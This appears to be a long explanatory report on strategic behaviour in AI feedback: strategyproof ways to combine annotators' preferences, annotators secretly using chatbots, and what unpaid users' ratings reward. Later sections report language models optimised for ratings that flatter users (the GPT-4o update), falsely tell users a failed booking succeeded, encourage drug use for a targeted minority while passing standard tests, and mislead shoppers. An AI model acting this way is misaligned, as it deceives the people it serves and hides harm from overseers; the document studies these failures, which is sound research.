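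Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. Her favourite is worth about 1 in total, and her second choice about k. The method therefore achieves only about 1/k of the possible value, or about 1% with 100 annotators.

Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't remove the limit. Suppose each of k annotators has a different favourite, but they all share a second choice that they value almost as much. The shared choice is worth about k in total, and each favourite about 1. A lottery picks only favourites, so it can never select the shared second choice.

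These are worst cases. If annotators mostly agree about what makes a good answer, even a rule that follows only one annotator's preferences will give most of them what they want.

### A median for every feature

To avoid the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. In the example of Ana and Ben, it could then write an answer with 0.75 points of detail and 0.5 points of caution, and they would have nothing to disagree about. People can still disagree about whether they want more or less of a feature, but the developer can settle the disagreement over each feature separately.

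The method first estimates each annotator's weights from her comparisons, with a margin of error around each estimate. It then takes the median weight across annotators for every feature. Finally, it looks for the model that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

With unlimited comparisons, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The model becomes as cautious as it can if the median weight on caution is positive, and as incautious as it can if the median is negative. An annotator who likes caution can't change the result by exaggerating how much she likes it, because her vote already counts in favor of caution.

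With limited data, a small incentive to exaggerate remains. An annotator who slightly prefers caution might appear to dislike it because of chance variation in her choices, and she could guard against this by overstating her preference. The most she can gain by misreporting is

constant × κ_i × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage factor κ_i is larger when her comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model might behave. If she judges four times as many comparisons, the limit on her gain falls by half.

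If everyone is honest, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most

constant × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour. The part before the plus sign comes from using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks as the developer adds annotators. The rest comes from errors in estimating people's weights, and it grows with the number of annotators unless each judges more pairs. To double the number of annotators without increasing this part, a developer would need about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. Since the formula gives an upper limit, the real requirement may be lower.

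Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators' weights are independent draws from one distribution in which extreme values are rare, so that the median approaches the mean. For that to happen, the distribution also has to be roughly symmetric. In the Pell Grant example, the median user loses 1 point from seeing the information, but users gain 3.2 points on average, and adding more users of the same kind won't close the gap. Using the median protects the developer from a minority that exaggerates, but it also means ignoring a minority that honestly cares more.

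### How far this is from real projects

The median method needs to know who made each comparison, whereas standard training pools everyone's choices anonymously. The median method also needs enough comparisons from each person to estimate their weights separately. Ignoring constants and coverage, the limit on what an annotator can gain by misreporting is about 0.12 with 1,000 comparisons and 15 features. Raising the number of features to 4,000 raises the limit to 2, which guarantees nothing if answers are worth between 0 and 1.

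Features of real answers are also hard to change separately. More detail usually makes an answer longer, and a blunter answer is often less warm. Adding up fixed features is another simplification. Many reward models do end with a weighted sum, but training also changes the features in it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* and note that their guarantees are only approximate when training changes the features.

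A median also protects against exaggeration only if each person has one vote. In the five-person example, suppose the person who wants 7 opens two more accounts and honestly reports 7 from all three. The reports are then 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7, and the median rises from 5 to 6. A company that collects feedback from anonymous users would have to prevent people from voting through multiple accounts before a median could help.

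### Letting a random annotator decide

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a different way to get honest reports. For each prompt, the developer draws an annotator at random and gives the answer that annotator would choose. In the five-person example, each person's answer (4, 5, 5, 6 or 7) is equally likely, so the average is 5.4, the same as the mean of the honest reports. The person who wants 7 gains nothing by reporting 10, because she would get 10 instead of 7 when she is drawn.

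The researchers show that ordinary RLHF can have the same effect on people's welfare as this lottery, provided that the pairs used in training match the choices the model will later face and each annotator always picks the answer she prefers. RLHF is strategyproof under those conditions. This differs from the results above because the model in this analysis chooses between two given answers, with probabilities that reflect the votes. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse methods that search for whatever has the highest score, which is closer to how developers use a reward model. Real annotators also waver, and someone who honestly picks A 73% of the time can gain by always picking it.

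A lottery can be a bad way to decide when a small group cares strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in choices about kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, and in comparisons of language-model answers by 2,387 annotators. They did not find it in any of the four datasets, and the lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. But they inferred people's preferences from existing choices, so nobody in the data was trying to influence the lottery. Some of the annotators who compared language-model answers would also have been worse off under the lottery than with a model that chose at random.

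### Making people pay for their influence

Another approach, called a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. In the example of Ana and Ben, Ana pays nothing if she is honest, because Ben gets 0.5 from answer A with or without her. If she lies and the method switches to B, Ben loses 0.5, so she has to pay 0.5, which is more than the 0.25 she gains from lying.

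*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to training. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), participants in this formulation may gain by manipulating the rule that combines several reward models. Payments of this kind work only if people can put a monetary value on the model's behaviour and are willing to pay it. Someone rich enough can then outbid everyone else without misreporting their preferences. An hourly contractor is unlikely to agree to pay for holding an unusual opinion, although a buyer could deduct the charge from a bonus. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical.

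*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) rewards accurate annotators with future influence instead of money. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the method, annotators give feedback in turn, and the system combines their reports in a weighted average. Over time, it gives more weight to the most accurate annotator, so annotators who exaggerate lose influence. The method needs a standard to measure accuracy against, which is difficult to find when people have different tastes. Hao and Duan also assume that annotators want to influence the estimated preferences, whereas someone with a stake in the model presumably cares about how it behaves.

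Research on incentives for annotators usually assumes they are contracted professionals, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out. Users may care more about how the model turns out, but a company can't easily charge them, and many won't stay long enough to worry about losing influence.

### Do people behave differently when they know they are training an AI?

The theories above describe people who calculate how to get the model they want. Treiman and colleagues tested a simpler possibility, that people change their choices when they know an AI will learn from them. Their experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

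In the 2023 paper's first experiment, 213 people from Prolific accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, where more money would be at stake. These people rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did, but the two groups did not clearly differ on the fairer offers.

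Perhaps they were only investing in better offers for themselves. The second experiment therefore included a group whose AI would meet other participants but never the people who trained it. That group rejected about as many unfair offers as the people who expected to meet their AI. The differences from the control groups, calculated here from the published test statistics and group sizes, were moderate to fairly large:

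| Experiment | Who would meet the AI? | Increase in rejections of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | about 0.36 standard deviations |
| 2 | The participant | about 0.62 standard deviations |
| 2 | Other participants only | about 0.69 standard deviations |

Participants in these experiments gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger sums might change the result.

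Feeling watched could also have led some people in the training groups to reject unfair offers. In every round, these groups saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder that an AI was learning, and the control group did not.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's account of the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Again, participants rejected more unfair offers when training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from the training. Participants later played another round, after the researchers told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit. If the same happened in annotation, the instructions for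 one project could affect an annotator's choices in the next.

The experiments didn't establish why people changed their behavior. The researchers never asked about motives, and Kool told the university that participants may just have followed their tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the future. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI. The results were much the same, which is hard to explain if people were trying to help later players.

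In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) report three experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other people would make in a later session. Participants who would make the later offers themselves had a selfish reason to accept everything during training, since the AI would then learn to accept unfair splits and they could earn more. Accepting also paid more immediately. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers concluded that they were relying more on intuition than on calculation.

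All these studies measured how people played a bargaining game, and none involved comparing a language model's answers. They make it plausible that people adjust their feedback to show how they think an AI should behave, but they offer little evidence of the calculated misreporting that the theories describe. A strategyproof training method would not prevent such adjustments, because the people making them aren't looking for an advantage.

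A developer may not want to prevent people from choosing differently when they know an AI is learning from them. Someone who accepts a $2 offer when no AI is learning, but rejects it when one is, may be expressing her considered view of fairness when she rejects it. Paid annotators always know that their choices will train or test a model, so their data doesn't show how they would have chosen otherwise.

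## How often do paid annotators let an AI model do the work?

An annotator comparing two answers can paste them into a chatbot with the prompt, ask which is better and submit whichever one it picks. Buyers often forbid this. Most of the evidence on how many people do it anyway comes from research platforms, where people answer surveys and write short texts, so it applies only loosely to feedback on AI models.

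### Why it can pay

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They expected the job to take about four minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. A worker who had a chatbot write the summary and finished in one minute would earn $60 an hour if the buyer accepted all her work, and still $30 if the buyer rejected half of it.

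The threat of dismissal can make cheating unprofitable. The chatbot saves her three minutes per summary, worth 75 cents at the rate she earns when she writes them herself. If dismissal would cost her $300 that she couldn't earn elsewhere, cheating pays only while the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 400 per summary.

An annotator can save time by skimming the answers she compares, but she may fail golden questions. A chatbot will usually get those right, and it may also do well on checks of agreement. For *TaP* (2025), people and AI models judged the same 300 pairs of answers. People agreed with each other on nearly 80% of the pairs, and with the models about as often or more. The models agreed with each other on over 90%. If everyone picks A half the time and nobody reports a tie, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule, which subtracts chance agreement, would pay two annotators who both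 relied on AI about 0.40 points per pair, and two who did their own work about 0.30.

### What people admit and what researchers detect

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated how many of the Mechanical Turk summaries came from a chatbot by training a classifier on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries by ChatGPT. The classifier rated 21 of 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely AI-written than not, and put the probability at 98% or higher for 15 (33%). The sample was tiny, and the researchers had picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. In a follow-up on Prolific about a month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues again estimated that about a third of summaries were AI-written (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023).

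Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero got a similar figure by asking about 800 Prolific participants, 34% of whom said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. That is a share of participants rather than of answers, and fewer than 10% said they used AI very often, according to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many said they used AI when the instructions were unclear.

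The share of workers who have ever used AI can be much larger than the share of answers produced with its help. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions they had made between December 2022 and February 2026. An AI model labelled the chats that overlapped with a study, and its labels agreed fairly well with a researcher's. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for help with at least one study, but only 1% of submissions involved it. The rate didn't rise over time, and 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

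This is the best evidence available because it doesn't depend on workers admitting to AI use or on guesses based on writing style. The estimate could still be too low, since three quarters of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

In a separate survey by Sehgal and colleagues, only 11% of workers who were asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. But about 63% of all the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, and if those weekly users behaved like the 408 workers, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had used AI on a study. Shame doesn't seem to explain the gap, because an indirect method that hid individual answers gave 14%, which is not clearly different from 11%. People may forget, since the 408 workers had made more than 1,700 submissions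 each on average and most had used AI on fewer than 2% of them.

The rate of AI use also seems to vary by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses and may have been working together.

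Researchers' own impressions are weaker evidence. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 reported seeing AI-written responses. One suspicious answer in five years of work would be enough for a researcher to be counted, and researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to take the survey. But the 56 who saw no AI-written responses may not have checked for them.

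### Ratings, comparisons and expert work

Most of these studies looked only at free text, but people also use chatbots to choose options, ratings or other answers from a limited set. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of assisted submissions involved answers of this kind. In 55% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or an evaluation.

There seems to be no comparable estimate for preference comparisons, written justifications or rubrics in commercial AI training. The 1% figure may be too low for this work, since workers used ChatGPT more on studies that took longer and paid more, as expert annotation does. But expert annotators have more to lose if they get caught.

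Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors who rate ChatGPT's responses have lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor told him that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which is too vague to give a rate. Another admitted using AI because "I just needed a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of his sources, says that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

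An earlier case involved Scale AI, a data company that then worked for Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises Inc. magazine's reporting on internal documents, which describe a flood of spam in an expert programme between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said the spammers often got paid. Scale AI disputes the story and says it removed spam before anything reached customers.

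### What happens to the data

AI-written answers resemble one another. The Prolific summaries that the classifier attributed to AI scored 46% on a measure of similarity, while the rest scored 27%. In Xu and Malkin's survey on drones and privacy, suspected AI answers covered more themes but left out things people cared about. Nearly 30% of the other participants wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 11% of suspected AI users.

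Something similar could happen to a reward model. In the earlier pair, 73% of people prefer A and the fitted gap is 1. If a fifth of annotators ask the same chatbot and it always picks A, A's recorded share rises to 78% and the gap to 1.29. If the chatbot always picks B, the gap falls to 0.34. Coin flips by the same number of people would only shrink the gap, to about 0.77. A chatbot's answers could also replace the opinions of some groups more often than others. Zulkey reports that men, Black participants, Republicans and graduates were more likely to say they used AI.

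The damage is worse when annotators are supposed to be checking a model. If a model states that Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president, an annotator who asks the same model whether that is correct will probably get a yes. Suppose annotators working alone catch 80% of a model's mistakes, and the model catches none of them. If 30% of the annotators start relying on the model, the group will catch only 56%.

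Showing people a model's suggestions can have a milder version of this effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled subjective material, some of them with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. Because of this shift, the model scored higher when the researchers graded it against those labels. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two measures of accuracy, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

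### When AI help improves feedback

AI can sometimes improve annotators' work. Access to search engines and other models helped in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* comparison described earlier, where the guidelines covered their use. An annotator who can't follow a proof may judge it better with a model's help than by guessing. Even undisclosed use of a chatbot would be better than the approach of one contractor Cox spoke to, who sometimes picks answers at random and sometimes deliberately picks the worst one to sabotage training.

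Researchers disagree about when crowd workers should be allowed to use AI, but few want a total ban. Of 120 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question on the subject, 12% said crowd workers should never use it, and about half accepted it for some purposes, such as polishing language or looking up facts. Disclosure matters a lot because a buyer who knows which judgments involved AI can analyse them separately, or decide to ask the model directly and pay less. Without disclosure, the buyer pays for a human opinion but may receive a model's, and may later use it to check that same model.

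For preference comparisons, it would make sense to let annotators use AI to check facts but not to choose the preferred response. That rule is hard to enforce, and the experiment with suggestions shows how easily AI help can influence annotators' judgments.

### Asking people not to, and making it harder

Veselovsky and colleagues tested deterrents on 720 Prolific workers. Some got a request to use their own words, and others an explicit request not to use AI. The researchers also showed some people the abstract as an image or disabled copying and pasting. Their classifier gave these estimates of AI use:

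| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Explicitly no AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request together with an obstacle cut AI use by over 40%, while the hint about people using their own words had little effect. However, even among summaries classified as human-written, those from people who got the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords. This may be because the classifier missed some good AI-written summaries in the other groups.

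Xu and Malkin also asked 50 Prolific participants to promise not to use AI. They flagged none of them for using it, compared with four in the group without the request, but the difference could be chance. Such requests may work better on AI agents than on people. In February 2026 the researchers told three agents to fill in the survey. Claude completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys but none of the 30 that asked for human answers. Perplexity completed 21 of the ordinary surveys and 7 of the others, and Gemini refused them all.

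With pasting disabled on Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. About 14% sent no keystroke data, which suggests that they had tampered with the page. The researchers recommend allowing pasting and recording it, since it is one of the better clues to AI use. Neither blocking nor recording pastes would help much with preference comparisons, because an annotator can photograph the screen, give the photo to a chatbot and click the response it picks without pasting anything.

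### Detection and false accusations

Many researchers look for people who finish suspiciously fast, which was one of the two most common signs of AI use in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, along with AI-like writing. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study were, if anything, slower, with a median time of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. Speed checks will catch people who click without reading, but may miss those who go back and forth to a chatbot.

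AI detectors have trouble with short answers. General-purpose detectors are meant for long texts, as *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out, and survey answers are often fragments. In 2023 one such detector, GPTZero, recognised only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. Their own classifier was about 97% accurate on abstracts it hadn't seen, but they had trained it for that one task. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers, so it can't check answers given by clicking. The rules for reviewers on the OpenAI projects call AI detectors unreliable and forbid using them.

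Asking workers afterwards whether they used AI isn't reliable either. In the experiment with 720 workers, 31 left strong evidence that they had, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's interface, but only 11 of them admitted it.

Even a good detector would wrongly flag many people where AI use is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-assisted work and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 30% of submissions involve AI, about 11% of its flags are wrong. If the true rate is 1%, as Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, 85% are wrong.

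Such mistakes can cost people money. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, 13 took no action, while 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment, with some doing more than one of these. On the OpenAI projects, reviewers must not tell contractors why they suspect them, because that would help cheats avoid detection. The rule also leaves an innocent contractor with nothing specific to rebut. A petition, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, alleges that the platform closed hundreds of accounts without explanation or appeal and kept what the workers had earned. It gives no figure for how many, if any, were accused of using AI.

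Many buyers make the opposite mistake and accept AI-assisted work. Researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, almost exactly the rate for other work. They paid the workers in all 60 cases where the instructions had explicitly banned AI.

Since a few people account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across many studies. With the hypothetical detector above, a buyer could wait for five flags in 20 tasks before acting. A worker who used AI on half of the tasks would get at least five flags 99% of the time, and an honest worker would 0.3% of the time. These figures assume that false alarms occur at random, but a person who naturally writes like a chatbot would be flagged repeatedly.

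## What do unpaid users reward when they rate an AI model?

Chatbot users aren't paid to rate answers, so they have no reason to fake a rating or get another model to supply one. They can skip rating if they don't care, and nearly everyone skips it. A developer who trains on the remaining ratings learns what a small, self-selected group liked at the moment they clicked.

### Why most people don't bother

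Some people rate an answer to vent. One of the 16 chatbot users interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) admitted to yelling at the chatbot "three or four times" before trying anything else. Others want to say thank you. People who use Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a message, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they often do so to end a conversation warmly. A user may also hope to get a better answer next time or to spare other people the same mistake.

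Hoping for a better model is a weak reason to rate carefully, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a careful rating takes a minute, which the user values at 25 cents, and makes the model worth a ten-thousandth of a cent more to each of 500 million users. The rating is worth $500 to all users combined, but the user who gave it gets only a ten-thousandth of a cent.

Unlike a rating, a typed complaint may get the user a better answer straight away. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google in the spring of 2025. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. An AI model used to detect emotion in their typed messages found it in about 8% of turns, and about seven in eight of those were negative. The model's labels matched the researchers' own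 in 75% of a sample, so the emotion figures are rough, but they fit the idea that people give feedback when it helps them finish the job.

Feedback rates elsewhere are similarly low. Users give a heart to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4% of which contained written feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper on learning from user conversations, positive feedback made up 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied users often leave without commenting.

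People give much more feedback when someone asks for it. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) asked participants in a trial to comment on each analysis they completed and received 96 submissions for 111 conversations, though these participants had agreed to help. People interviewed by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues said that explaining what was wrong was hard and that repeating the request or starting again was easier. Some of the less experienced ones didn't know they could give feedback. In a second study, 20 people gave more and better feedback through an interface designed to remove these obstacles than through ordinary ChatGPT.

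Low response rates matter most when pleased and annoyed users respond at different rates. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 answers please the user, and 1% of pleased users and 6% of annoyed ones leave a rating. The developer gets 90 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, so 40% of ratings are negative although only 10% of answers annoyed the user. The developer can still use the ratings to compare two models if each group's response rate is the same for both. But a model that prompts more of its pleased users to leave a rating will look better even if its answers are no better.

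### Rating advice before trying it

Users usually rate advice before they know whether it worked. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem as a difference between two values:

value she expects = Σ P(outcome | her beliefs after the answer) × value of the outcome

value she gets = value of the actual outcome

A user who rates a chatbot's answer immediately is rating the value she expects to get from it, which the chatbot can raise by making her too optimistic. For example, a customer might want a television with 8K resolution when the shop has none. Suppose buying nothing is worth 0 to her, buying the wrong set is worth −1, and buying the cheapest suitable set is worth 1. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it tells her that one of the sets is 8K, she buys it expecting 1 and gets −1. Training on immediate ratings rewards the false answer,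 while training on ratings she gives after unpacking the television penalises it.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model, Llama 3 8B, as shopping assistants. One learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings given after a simulated purchase. Another AI model played the customers during training. The researchers then recruited 200 people on Prolific, gave each a requirement such as 8K resolution, and had them question one of the assistants about products whose features they couldn't see. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

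| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served people better. The purchases were imaginary, though, and each had one clear requirement. Real advice about a job or an illness may take months to prove right or wrong, luck affects the result, and few users would come back to rate it. Liang and colleagues suggest simulating the consequences instead, but the value of that method depends on how accurate the simulation is.

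Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, suggest that real users have the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, looking for cases where Claude might have distorted someone's view of reality, or where someone had handed Claude a moral judgment or a personal decision. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was much lower where users had already acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and many of those users expressed regret. But it was above average where users had adopted false beliefs, apparently without realising it, so hindsight makes ratings more accurate only when people find out that the advice was bad.

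The study can't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Severe cases were also rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

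According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says they can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so we can't tell from this case how much harm the ratings did.

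User ratings also helped the update pass its tests. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use it. The people who tried this version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's launch checks did not test for flattery, and it went ahead because of the favourable results. A model trained to please people immediately is likely to do well in a test that measures the same thing, so the user trial offered little protection against flattery.

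OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Experiments on training from user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported more extreme behaviour in a simulation five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers took a small model that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it towards answers that got good ratings from other AI models playing its users. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users, who couldn't see the error, that the booking had gone through. In another, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them.

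The harmful behaviour appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The model encouraged those users and gave the rest ordinary advice, because that combination earned the highest ratings overall. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples during training didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the data. When the researchers filtered out harmful conversations, the booking model stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them.

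Williams and colleagues chose in advance which simulated users would reward harmful answers. Their experiment therefore shows how training on such ratings can affect a model, but not how many real people would give them.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of Meta's chatbot messages would get a heart from users, then trained language models on that prediction alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Giving predicted hearts a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% over a version trained without this reward, and tripling that weight raised it by 28% over the same version. If the starting rate was close to the usual 0.1%, the 28% increase is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

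The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further when hearts were given the larger weight. The reward model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. With too much weight on hearts, a model would repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This may be because users often give hearts when they say goodbye, so a model can get more hearts by saying goodbye affectionately.

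Han and colleagues still have a reasonable case for listening to users. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not care about the same things as users. Hearts also measure something fairly stable, since the predicted and actual rates of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the model. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, although people who already liked the chatbot would naturally do both.

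### Does a written complaint teach more than a thumb?

Written feedback contains more information about how to correct an answer than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that much of it was noisy. Some users praised a model for answering improper requests, often as part of an attempt to get round its safety training. When the researchers used complaints to write better answers and trained models on them, the models improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

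Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual way of measuring the benefit hides it. They first removed complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as a request for a pasta recipe followed by a demand that it be vegan. About half the feedback failed this test. They then asked AI models to revise 1,000 answers, with and without seeing the user's complaint:

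| Model revising the answer | Fixed the problem without the complaint | Fixed it with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge often missed the improvement. When only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A similar problem may have affected Liu, Zhang and Choi's comparisons. Their reward model preferred a model's answer that used the user's complaint to a fresh answer by the same model only 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint, compared with 48% when it was.

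The table probably overstates how clear the gain is, because another AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's. Agreement was much better on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged. The complaint also helped on those answers, raising the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%. These experiments tested whether a complaint helps a model repair one answer, and a model trained on thousands of complaints might not improve as much.

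### Voting between anonymous models

Public voting sites give people something in return for a judgment. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a visitor types any prompt and gets free answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four buttons: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which satisfies the visitor's curiosity and stops a famous name from influencing the choice. The votes also feed a widely cited leaderboard, so visitors who care about the ranking can influence it slightly.

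Voters wrote the prompt themselves, so they are well placed to judge whether an answer is what they wanted, but less so to judge whether it is true, especially if they asked because they didn't know. Many also come to test the models, and Liu, Zhang and Choi note that conversations from the site contain more odd and badly defined tasks than ordinary use does.

Users' votes correlate with the style of an answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, using a Bradley–Terry model that also accounted for formatting, length and language. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, one with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 52.6% of the time, and one with a more varied vocabulary would win about 53.9%. These advantages are small, but some models use bold text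 in nearly every answer. Adjusting for style moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places.

This is not necessarily a bias, because bold text can make an answer easier to use. If style had misled voters, adjusting the ranking for style should have made it match outside tests of ability more closely. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured ability better than the raw one, and they recommend publishing both. Arena has shown its style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

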